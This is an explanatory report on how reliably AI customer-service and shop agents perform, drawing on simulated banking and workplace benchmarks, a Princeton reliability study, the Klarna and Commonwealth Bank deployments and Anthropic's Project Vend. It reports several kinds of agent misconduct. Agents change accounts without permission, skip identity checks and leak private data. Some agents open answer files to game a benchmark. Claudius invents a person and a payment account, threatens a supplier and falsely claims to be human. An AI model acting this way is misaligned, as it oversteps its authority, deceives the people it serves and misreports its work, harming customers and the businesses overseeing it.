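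Under Rho-Bank's rules, an unrequested dispute would stop the customer from closing the card or raising its limit until the bank had resolved it. Sierra considers Claude Opus 4.7 better at stopping in time than Opus 4.6, which acted more readily.

The strongest agents also search again when the conversation changes, while weak ones search only at the start. When a customer grew frustrated, GPT-5.5 looked up the rules for handing the case to a person, while weaker models carried on as before. GPT-5.5 still searched less than GPT-5.2, about nine times per task instead of 19, because its queries were more precise. This fits with GPT-5.2's long waits in the first study, where it spent much of the time on searches that found little.

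### Giving the agent written procedures

If agents struggle to piece procedures together from hundreds of documents, a bank could write down the main procedures in one place. Lim and colleagues tried this by adding three short files of plain instructions to what the agent reads at the start. One listed the conditions and correct order for common banking operations. The other two explained how to run a conversation and how to search the manual.

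They compared agents with and without the files, using five fairly cheap models. Overall, the files made no difference. Agents with them completed 73 tasks that the plain agents failed, and failed 71 that the plain agents completed. When the agents had to find the documents themselves, these counts were 37 and 22. When the researchers supplied the right documents, they were 36 and 49. Lim and colleagues conclude that written procedures help when they supply information the agent lacks, and may distract it when it already has what it needs. No single model improved significantly, and each task ran only once, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

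The files did make individual actions more accurate. The share of state-changing actions with the correct details rose by 1 to 11 percentage points for every model, with or without the right documents. This rarely changed the final score because a typical task needs eight such actions and the agent has to get all of them right.

Lim and colleagues also tried a stricter approach, a program that moved the agent through fixed stages, such as identifying the customer, planning and carrying out the plan. The agent could use only certain tools at each stage. With the right documents supplied, the program cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 46% to 20%. It was mainly meant to stop the agent from changing an account before checking the customer's identity, but it sometimes identified the wrong stage of the conversation and let the change through.

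A much simpler rule worked for the plain agent. The researchers had the software block every state-changing action until the identity check had succeeded, and none of the agent's 467 state-changing actions came before the check. The agent scored 49%, about the same as without the rule, though the cost per task rose from about one cent to two. The software only has to test whether the check is on record, whatever the agent is trying to do. A bank can enforce other rules in the same way if a program can test the condition, such as a waiting period or an unpaid balance, but this wouldn't help an agent choose the best savings account.

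Such a block could matter a great deal for weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed something before checking the customer's identity in 42% of tasks. The written procedures reduced this to 16%, but its success rate also fell, from 25% to 16%. Rates like these depend on the simulated customer. Qwen3.5-Flash broke the identity rule in 32% of tasks with one and 10% with another, so a bank can't compare safety figures from tests that simulate the customer differently.

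### Learning from past cases

An AI model normally starts each conversation without any memory of earlier ones. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells memory software for agents, tested whether a shared store of lessons would help. After each conversation, the agent learned whether it had succeeded. In one version, it also saw the correct sequence of actions whenever it had failed. It then wrote a short rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could look up in later conversations.

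The agents attempted all 97 tasks four times. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's average score rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. The model completed 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth. Mistral Large, a weaker French model that a bank can run on its own computers, improved its score from 6.4% to 17.0% with corrections. When told only whether it had succeeded, it reached 10.3%.

These gains are large, but the agents were repeating tasks whose answers they had already seen. Tablan and colleagues argue that the agent still has to recognise the situation, because the simulated customer words things differently each time. They also gave each model the rules the other had written. Mistral Large scored 28.9% with Claude's rules, better than with its own, which suggests that rules written by one model can help another.

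In the first round, the agent did about as well as one with no memory, even though its memory held lessons from most of the earlier tasks by the time it reached the later ones. The lessons helped when the same case came back but did little for new cases. That could still be valuable to a bank, where many customers have the same problem, if someone supplies reliable corrections. Every correction in the experiment was right and arrived immediately, but in a real bank some would be late or wrong, and an agent could then apply a mistaken rule to every similar case.

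## Running the same task again: the Princeton reliability study

Repeated runs of the banking tasks showed that GPT-5.5 is erratic. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured three things those runs didn't show: whether the agent handles a database timeout, whether it can identify when it is probably wrong, and how much damage its mistakes do. They measured these separately from accuracy and presented the results in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

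Rabanser and colleagues borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and car-making, where engineers require more than good average performance before approving a system. Engineers also ask whether it does the same thing every time, whether it copes with bad conditions, whether anyone can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm a failure does. The researchers call these four dimensions consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and score each from 0 to 1.

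### Consistency and robustness

Suppose two passengers with the same kind of ticket ask an airline's agent for a refund on the same grounds. If it pays one and refuses the other, it is inconsistent, and the airline may face a complaint or a lawsuit. To measure this, a tester runs each task several times and notes *p*, the share of runs that succeed. Then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)².

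A task that the agent solves 80% of the time scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36. A task it solves half the time scores 0, and a task it always or never solves scores 1. The two agents in the first section have the same 80% success rate, but the erratic Agent A would score 0.36 and the steady Agent B would score 1.

An agent that fails every task also scores 1. The researchers wanted a measure that wouldn't rise just because accuracy rose, so the score means little without the success rate. Testing with only a few runs also inflates an erratic agent's score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0, because some tasks would look consistent by luck.

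Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the team's latest results, describes an error in the original formula for outcome consistency. The formula gave 0 to any task with mixed results, even one that the agent solved four times out of five. Readers spotted the mistake and the team corrected it, so scores from before the correction are too low.

The consistency dimension also covers whether the agent takes the same kinds of action in the same order, and whether it uses about the same time and money. If the agent follows a different route each time, its work is harder to audit even when the refund is right.

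Robustness is the agent's success rate in altered conditions divided by its success rate in normal conditions, capped at 1. If an airline's agent completes 80 of 100 bookings normally and 72 when customers word the same requests differently, its robustness to rewording is 72/80, or 0.9. The same ratio measures how well the agent handles failing tools and data in an unfamiliar format.

### Calibration and discrimination

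An airline could let its agent handle the cases it is sure about and pass the rest to service staff, but only if the agent's confidence is a good indicator of whether it is right. The researchers call this predictability, and it has two parts. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so a well-calibrated agent is right in about 80% of the cases it calls 80% certain. Discrimination is how well the agent's confidence separates the cases it got right from those it got wrong.

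Suppose two agents each handle ten refunds and get eight right. Agent C assigns 80% confidence to all ten, while Agent D assigns 60% to the eight it got right and 40% to the two it got wrong.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 80% | 80% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Agent D | 60% | 40% | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The tester measures calibration by grouping cases with similar confidence, finding the average gap between confidence and success rate, and subtracting it from 1. Agent C's confidence matches its success rate exactly. Agent D got every case right when it was 60% confident and every case wrong when it was 40% confident, so it was 40 points off in both groups. The tester measures discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and finding the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. A tie counts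 as half, and guessing would score 0.5.

Agent D is much more useful to the airline, despite its poor calibration. If service staff take every case where its confidence is below 50%, they catch both mistakes and leave the other eight cases to the agent. They can't use Agent C's confidence to decide which cases to take.

The study's overall predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Agents C and D both score 0.84, so an agent's score can improve without the agent getting better at identifying its own mistakes.

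### Safety

Safety here means that the agent does limited harm when something goes wrong. For example, an airline's agent might change the right booking but skip the identity check. The task succeeds, yet a fraudster could exploit the same lapse. The researchers therefore record how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the worst violation in each task is: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Then

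safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity in those tasks).

Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports violations in about 5% of GPT-5.2's airline tasks, with an average severity of 0.625. This gives a safety score of 0.97, but an airline with 1,000 such cases a day would still have about 50 violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

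### How the researchers tested the agents

The Princeton study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after the researchers dropped those with faulty answer keys. The second was GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant questions, each with one short correct answer. To answer a question, an agent may have to browse the web, open files and reason through several steps.

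Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off random word choice in the models that allowed it, but results still varied, partly because a server can round the same calculation differently depending on how busy it is.

They then ran the tasks again under altered conditions:

- GPT-4o reworded each request in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences.
- Each tool call had a 20% chance of running into a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
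- Data arrived in a different format. A departure time of "14:00:00", for example, became "2:00 PM".

The agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. At an airline, a refund would already have gone out by then. To stop a mistake, the airline would have to ask for the rating before the agent issued a refund or made any other change, and the agent might judge its chances of success less accurately at that point.

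### Moderate gains in customer service, hardly any on open questions

Across the two years of model releases, reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks are easier because the agent has a fixed set of tools and few valid ways to do each task, while an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

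Princeton's *Benchmark* reports that the 15 agents' accuracy on GAIA ranged from 12.9% to 79.2%, but their overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.85. The reliability range is narrow partly because of how the researchers defined reliability. The least and most accurate agents both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, the first because it kept failing the same questions and the second because it kept solving them. Given that score, the most accurate agent must have answered at least about 59% of the questions correctly on all five runs, and the least accurate no more than 13%, which is a big difference for a customer.

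The version of GPT-5.2 that doesn't reason before answering completed 60% of the airline tasks and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency. If its chance of success had been 60% on every task, it would have scored only about 0.23 over five runs. It was therefore much more like Agent B than Agent A, but roughly a fifth to a third of the tasks still came out differently from one run to the next.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suspect that larger models vary more because they find more ways to do a task. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which could spoil a task like Mei Patel's.

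**Faults and rewording.** Most agents handled tool faults well in both sets of tasks. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy. When GPT-4o reworded the questions, nine of them lost more than 15% of their normal accuracy. The most advanced models lost little when the airline tasks were reworded, probably because a reworded request still leads to the same few tool calls, while a reworded question can lead to a different web search. Even so, Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives rewording scores as low as 0.84 among the agents it ranks as most robust.

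The agents' good results in the fault tests are weaker evidence than they look. In the researchers' pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. If the software works that way, only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent. The rewording tests may make the agent look more fragile than it is, because GPT-4o could have lost details in the rewording.

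**Confidence.** Agents' stated confidence now matches their success rates more closely, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. But all the agents were still overconfident on the airline tasks, and GPT-5.2's stated confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 27 percentage points.

Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. But the airline agents had started from a very low level. For most of them, setting aside the cases they were least sure of raised accuracy no more than setting aside cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly. Discrimination was generally higher on GAIA, although the most accurate agent there had the lowest discrimination score, 0.57.

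On the airline tasks, the researchers checked for rule violations such as changes the customer hadn't authorised, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks, and cases where a customer persuaded the agent to ignore a rule. Princeton's *Key Findings* lists wrong charges and refunds as the most common violation. The newest models broke the rules much less often, and serious violations were rare.

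All the airline results come from only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for about four percentage points. The researchers used only one scaffold for each set of tasks, and a different one might change the results. They also used GPT-4o, now an old model, to identify violations, and it may have missed some or flagged some that weren't there.

The team also had to correct the GAIA results. While checking the scaffold, they found that agents could open a file containing the answers, and that some had gone straight to websites with copies of them. The team blocked access to both before producing the final results.

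### Would a capable enough agent simply be reliable?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability follows from capability only at perfect accuracy, and that today's agents are far from it. An agent that never made mistakes would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence every time. Two agents that do make mistakes can be equally accurate and still differ as much as Agents A and B, so reliability has to be measured separately.

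The objection is somewhat stronger than their reply suggests, because high accuracy guarantees high consistency well before accuracy reaches 100%. By their formula, an agent that completes 95% of its tasks must score at least 0.81 for outcome consistency, and one that completes 99% must score at least 0.96. But high accuracy in a controlled test doesn't guarantee that an agent can handle reworded requests or recognise its own mistakes.

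In *New Paper*, an essay about an early version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that very high accuracy could eliminate the problem. They put the threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% for agents that work alone where mistakes have serious consequences, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. Reliability would reach 100% in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line, but they don't expect it to, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

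### Newer models in a simulated workplace

The newest model in the Princeton study dates from May 2026. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports results for 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Victor Barres also led the work on the phone-company test.

In each of the 100 tasks, the agent spends a day in a job at a simulated organisation, such as customer service or logistics. Requests arrive by email, chat and calendar, and AI models play the agent's colleagues. The work itself is simple, but it is hard to know whose approval the agent needs, what it may promise a customer and what it must keep private. A separate AI model grades the day against a list of things the agent must or must not do, and the agent passes only if it gets every item right.

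In one task, GPT-6.2 Astra acts as programming director at a television station and has to rearrange the schedule after a network broadcast displaces a local show. It passed one of three runs. In the other two, it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those runs, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

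GPT-6.2 Astra was the best agent overall, solving 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three graded runs, it solved 84.0% at least once but only 50.0% all three times. It did something forbidden in 54 of its 92 failed runs. Those 54 runs made up nearly a fifth of all its graded runs.

The table shows four of the models, each at its highest reasoning setting. The last column gives scores calculated by applying the Princeton formula to Barres and colleagues' counts. These scores aren't comparable with Princeton's own because they are based on three runs per task instead of five.

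| | Single run | At least once in three | Every time | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% | 0.81 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 8.1% | 0.83 |

By the Princeton measure, the best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, is less consistent than Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model that passes fewer than a fifth of its runs. This supports Rabanser and colleagues' view that consistency doesn't simply come with capability. But Astra solves six times as many tasks in all three runs, which would matter more to an employer. Capability has made agents much more dependable in this sense, even though Astra still fails half the tasks at least once in three runs.

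It has helped less with restraint. The three weakest agents left work undone 5.4 times as often as the three strongest, but overstepped their authority only 2.4 times as often and leaked private information only 1.7 times as often. When a model was allowed to reason for longer, it failed to do something required 30% less often, but failed to hold back only 10% less often.

Barres and colleagues also compared their results with an index of general capability from Epoch AI. Models that scored higher on the index tended to pass more of the checks overall, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. For keeping confidences, the correlation was only 0.30, but this result rests on 36 checks. The gap between the two correlations was also no longer statistically significant without the models used to select the tasks and those models' successors.

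The tasks are also harder than average office work, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of four models had failed. Professionals who tried some of them without AI help passed every check on 6% of their workdays, though they were new to the company and the simulated clock ran eight times faster than real time. The AI grader was, if anything, lenient. It disagreed with human reviewers on eight of 150 runs, all of which it passed and they failed.

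AI graders do much worse without a list of what to check. When Barres and colleagues asked five models whether the agent had handled the day well, four approved most of the failed runs. Princeton's judge had a list of rules, which makes its verdicts on violations more credible, though the list was much less specific to each task.

Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, found a similar lack of restraint in agents analysing factory data. They gave 13 recent models data to analyse in stages, where the result of one stage shows whether the next is valid. For example, an agent shouldn't analyse readings from a measuring instrument that turns out to be too inaccurate. The agents went on 92% of the time when they should have, but stopped or changed course only 19% of the time when that was the right decision. When they wrongly went on, they had often correctly reported the result that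 ruled out the next step.

That 19% may make the agents look worse than they are, because any forbidden calculation counted as a failure even if the agent never used the result. Experts who read a sample of the reports found that the reports relied on invalid evidence in about 47% of such cases. When the instructions said that a justified stop counted as completing the work, the top-ranked agent made the right choice in 79% of these cases instead of 23%, but it also stopped more often when it should have continued. The other 12 agents stayed below 50%.

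## Klarna and Commonwealth Bank: replacing service staff

Unlike the simulated tests, real customer chats come with no answer key, so a company with millions of them usually judges its agent by what it can count, such as chats closed, minutes taken and money saved. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, has published such figures since early 2024.

### Klarna's first month

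On 27 February 2024, Klarna announced that its new AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna estimated that this equaled the work of 700 full-time staff. The announcement, reproduced in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot*, also said that customers finished their errands in under two minutes instead of 11, that they were as satisfied with the assistant as with service staff, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

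OpenAI, which supplies the model, lists refunds and returns among the tasks Klarna's assistant can handle. Direct Selling News reported at the time that customers could still choose to talk to a person. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tried the assistant in 2024 and found that it made nothing up but mostly repeated the company's documents and soon passed him to service staff. He called it basically a filter in front of customer support, according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025).

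Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, similarly told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that the agent can handle the many simple, repetitive questions Klarna receives, while people take the more complicated ones. Customers had complained to Klarna that they got generic answers when they asked about anything unusual. Klarna's headline figures don't separate the refunds the agent issued from the questions it only answered, so they can't show how often it completes a state-changing action correctly.

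### The chief executive's second thoughts

Klarna had meanwhile stopped hiring, and its workforce shrank by more than a thousand people. In February 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that AI could already do every job people do. Three months later he told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised its customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

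The reversal that many news reports described was small. Ivanova reports that Klarna had taken on two freelancers in a pilot that let people choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. The company kept the agent in service and still wasn't replacing employees who left. A spokesperson described Klarna as "very much still AI-first".

Klarna's published figures did not show the decline in quality that Siemiatkowski described. Its report for the first quarter of 2025 stated that consumer satisfaction had not dropped after the assistant's launch. In May, a spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive that the agent handled two-thirds of inquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had cut repeat issues by 25%. These match the launch figures, as a drop from 11 minutes to two is a cut of 82%. Either the agent's performance had barely changed in over a year or Klarna was repeating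 numbers from the first month.

### 853 staff and $60 million

When Klarna presented its results for the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the agent was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. Klarna again said that customers were as satisfied with the agent as with staff. Yet customer service and operations cost the company $50 million that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier.

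These numbers are consistent. Klarna had 32% more active users than a year before, so its service cost per user had fallen by about 10%. The $60 million is presumably the difference between what Klarna spent and what it thinks it would have spent without the agent, and outsiders can't check that estimate. Growth in users may also explain most of the 22% rise from 700 to 853, since the agent could have achieved it by answering the same sorts of question for more people.

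Klarna's 2026 results are a little less favourable. Klarna (2026) reports that customer service and operations cost $58 million in the second quarter, up 14% from $51 million, while the number of active users grew by only 8%. The cost per user rose by about 5%, although revenue rose faster still. The category covers more than customer chats, and the announcement gives no figure for the agent, so it isn't clear whether the agent contributed to the increase. Klarna is still developing AI products, and in November 2026 it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that finds and buys products for the customer (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

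### What a closed chat shows

"The work of 700 staff" measures the number of chats handled, so a chat with a wrong answer counts as much as one with a right answer. Dividing 2.3 million conversations by 700 gives about 3,300 a month for each member of staff. At 11 minutes each, those would take about 600 hours, nearly four times a normal working month, so Klarna presumably assumed that its staff handle several chats at once or that customers spend much of the 11 minutes waiting.

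Another common measure is the resolution rate, the share of chats that close without help from staff, including chats where the customer gave up.

Suppose 1,000 people contact a shop in one day. The agent closes 600 chats and solves the problem in 540. Staff take the other 400 and solve 360. The shop then makes the button for reaching a person harder to find, and 200 more chats end with the agent. These are harder cases, so the agent solves only 80 of them, and the other 120 customers give up.

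| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chats closed without staff | 600 (60%) | 800 (80%) |
| Problems solved by the agent | 540 | 620 |
| Problems solved by staff | 360 | 180 |
| All problems solved | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) |

Twice as many customers leave with their problem unsolved, even though the shop can report that its resolution rate has risen by 20 points and that its staff have half as much to do. It can also truthfully report that the agent solves more problems than before.

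Satisfaction scores can miss customers who give up, because they may not stay to fill in a survey. Comparing the agent's score with the staff's is also misleading if staff get the harder cases. An agent that earns the same score on easier requests might do much worse on the staff's cases.

Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries is better evidence, since customers often come back when their problem isn't solved. But repeat inquiries also fall when customers give up or, if the company counts only chats, when they phone instead. A shop would learn more by taking a random sample of closed chats and checking in its own records whether each customer got the right refund. To compare the agent with its staff, it could randomly assign some requests to one or the other.

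### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Commonwealth Bank, the largest in Australia, ran into trouble by basing staff cuts on a reported fall in call volume. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, it planned to replace 45 of them with a new AI voice bot on its customer inquiries line. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the union complained that the bank had given no evidence for this, despite requests.

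Staff told the union that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts. A spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The bank apologised to the 45 employees and let them keep their roles, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment.

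That statement does not mention calls. The union's announcement, *WIN*, reports a more specific admission that managers had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which relays a report in the Australian Financial Review, says the bank also conceded that workloads had grown.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. The bot may have handled 2,000 a week while the total rose for other reasons. The bank's contact centre takes about 50,000 calls a day (Tarre, 2026, *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI*), so 2,000 a week is less than 1% of the total. The normal increase in calls during a busy month could be larger than that.

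The figure of 2,000 calls a week also looks too small to justify 45 job cuts. Information Age reports that the bank has 2,400 contact centre staff. On these rough figures, an average employee takes more than 100 calls a week, so 2,000 calls would occupy fewer than 20 employees. That number could be higher if many of the 50,000 calls never reach staff.

Commonwealth Bank wrongly forecast how many people it would need, which can leave a bank short of staff even if its bot correctly handles every call it takes. In their public statements, neither the bank nor the union complained that the bot gave customers wrong answers.

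### The same bank a year later

Commonwealth Bank has since expanded its use of AI in customer service, and its newer system is a fairer test of whether a bank's agent can last. The bank built it with Microsoft, and by July 2026 it was handling more than two million conversations a month by phone and message. A central agent works out what each customer wants and decides where to send the request:

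- A chatbot answers simple questions, and looks up current public information if it needs to.
- Regulated matters, such as a fraud dispute, follow a fixed procedure.
- Customers whose words suggest that they are vulnerable go to a member of staff, who receives a summary of the conversation and suggested replies from an AI assistant.

This keeps the model from improvising on disputes, which caused agents a lot of trouble in the simulated bank. The bank says about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were "resolved end to end within the messaging channel".

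The figure covers only self-service messages, so it excludes phone calls. A chat could stay "within the messaging channel" even if a staff member took over by message. Tarre doesn't explain how the bank tells a solved problem from an abandoned one. The figure also can't be compared with scores from the simulated bank, where the tasks are more awkward than most real requests. The system probably handles a large volume of routine messages, and the bank was probably content to keep it, but the error rate is unknown.

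The bank's reversal on job cuts didn't last either. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported in November that Commonwealth Bank was expected to have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of the year. The article attributes job losses at Australian banks to both AI and offshoring, but doesn't say how many of the 1,000 are due to each.

### How often companies withdraw an agent

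Two well-known cases can't show how common such reversals are. The most quoted figure comes from Sinch, which sells the messaging and calling services that customer-facing agents run on. Its *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74% of companies with a live agent had shut one down or rolled one back.

The survey covered 2,527 managers and executives in ten countries in January 2026, according to *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026). All of them worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees and were responsible for their organisation's AI communications strategy. An outside panel company recruited them. Sinch paid for the research and states that it did not direct the findings.

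Respondents reported whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". About 31% said yes and cited leaked personal data. Another 22% cited hallucination, where the model made something up, or a risk to the brand, and 16% cited a lack of auditability, which meant nobody could trace what the agent had done. A few gave another governance reason, and about a quarter said no or didn't know.

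The 74% includes minor repairs as well as abandoned projects, in unknown proportions. A company with five agents would answer yes if it had once returned one of them to an earlier version for an afternoon. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports that 98% of respondents were increasing their investment in AI, which suggests that few had abandoned it. The 74% also covers only companies that had deployed an agent, which made up 62% of the sample according to Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), so about 46% of all the companies surveyed had withdrawn one.

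The survey may also miss failures because it left out organisations that were neither using nor planning to use AI with customers, some of which may have tried an agent and dropped it. Its listed reasons don't include poor service either. Klarna complained about quality and Commonwealth Bank made a mistake about staffing, so it isn't clear that either company would have answered yes.

The rate varied from 66% in technology companies to 85% in professional services, with financial services at 69%. It was 81% among companies that considered their safeguards fully mature. Sinch suggests that these companies notice failures that others overlook, which is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. They may instead have run more agents for longer and so had more chances to withdraw one. Sinch found that, at least in financial services, they were also the furthest along in deployment.

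Sinch's commercial interest is clearest in its argument that the withdrawals stem from underlying problems with communications infrastructure, which it sells. It notes that 91% of companies that had withdrawn an agent had considered or were considering a new provider. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between respondents' satisfaction with their infrastructure and their confidence in deploying AI, but both are opinions from the same person. Sinch also found that confident companies withdrew agents about as often as others, so the correlation does little to explain why agents fail.

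### What customers report

Some customer surveys cast doubt on companies' claims that customers like AI agents as much as human staff. In October 2026, Five9, which sells contact-centre software, published a survey of 3,000 consumers. *Why customers are fed up with AI chatbots* (Vartabedian, 2026) reports that 46% rated their latest experience with a chatbot or other AI channel positively, compared with about two-thirds for phone, email and in-person service. Nearly half of those who gave up on the AI and turned to a person did so because it had repeatedly misunderstood them.

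The survey combines good and bad systems from many companies, so Klarna's agent could still be as popular as Klarna reports. Customers may also use chatbots for simple questions and phone about difficult ones. If so, the chatbots handled easier requests, and the gap understates how much customers prefer a person for the same problem.

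## An AI that runs a shop: Project Vend and Andon Market

Klarna's agent handles one customer's request at a time. In spring 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let an agent nicknamed Claudius run an entire shop. The shop was just a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models, helped to set it up and restocked it by hand.

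The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices, reordered goods and dealt with its customers, Anthropic employees, over Slack. It also had to avoid going bankrupt. Anthropic gave it tools to search the web, email wholesalers and change prices at the checkout, but didn't tell it that Andon Labs was playing the wholesaler. The agent kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

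### Why a shop is harder than a refund

A tester can write down the correct outcome of a refund in advance but can't do the same for a shop, because nobody knows it. For example, Claudius raised the price of Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95 when demand was high, but a tester couldn't check against an answer key whether $3.25 would have been better.

The agent's goals of keeping customers happy and making a profit also conflict, since a discount pleases the customer but costs the shop money. A written returns policy settles most conflicts of this kind beforehand, but Claudius had to weigh the two goals each time someone asked for a deal.

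Mistakes also build up: an agent that sells goods for less than they cost has less money for its next order, and customers who hear about a discount ask for one too. Software seldom catches such mistakes. For example, a till will accept a price that is too low, and the rise in sales can look like success.

### Phase one: a shop that lost money

Claudius was good at finding things. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It also followed a suggestion to take advance orders for unusual items. It refused requests for sensitive goods and for instructions on making harmful substances.

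It was much worse at making money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind, although six cans cost $15 online. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

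Claudius lost the most money on metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others began ordering metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and sold them at a loss.

Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. It handed out many discount codes, let other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. A discount of that size cuts the profit on a drink bought for $2 and sold for $3 from $1 to 25 cents. When an employee questioned the offer, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

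Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business. The company suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, and thought that better instructions and tools would fix many of the failures.

### The agent that claimed to be human

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon The Simpsons.

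The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send a string of emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, where security explained that, as a joke, someone had modified it to believe it was human. After telling employees this, it went back to running the shop.

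Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or why it ended. The set-up had misled the agent in some ways, for example by presenting Slack messages as email. An agent like this relies on its notes for anything that has dropped out of its context window, so a false entry could affect its decisions long after the conversation that produced it.

### Phase two: steadier profits

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports what happened after the company changed almost everything about the shop. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the agent a system for tracking customers and orders, an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a tool for collecting payment before ordering. The agent still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

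Anthropic also made Claudius follow procedures. In phase one, it had tended to answer a request with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Now it had to research both before answering. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

Two more agents joined the business. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set targets for Claudius, and Clothius designed T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. The shop also gained a second machine in San Francisco and opened branches in Anthropic's New York and London offices.

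Anthropic published charts of the results rather than full accounts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October to December. Stress balls, the best-selling product, had a margin of over 40%, while branded hats sold at a 50% loss. Anthropic acknowledged that the business still could not reliably profit from even its most popular items.

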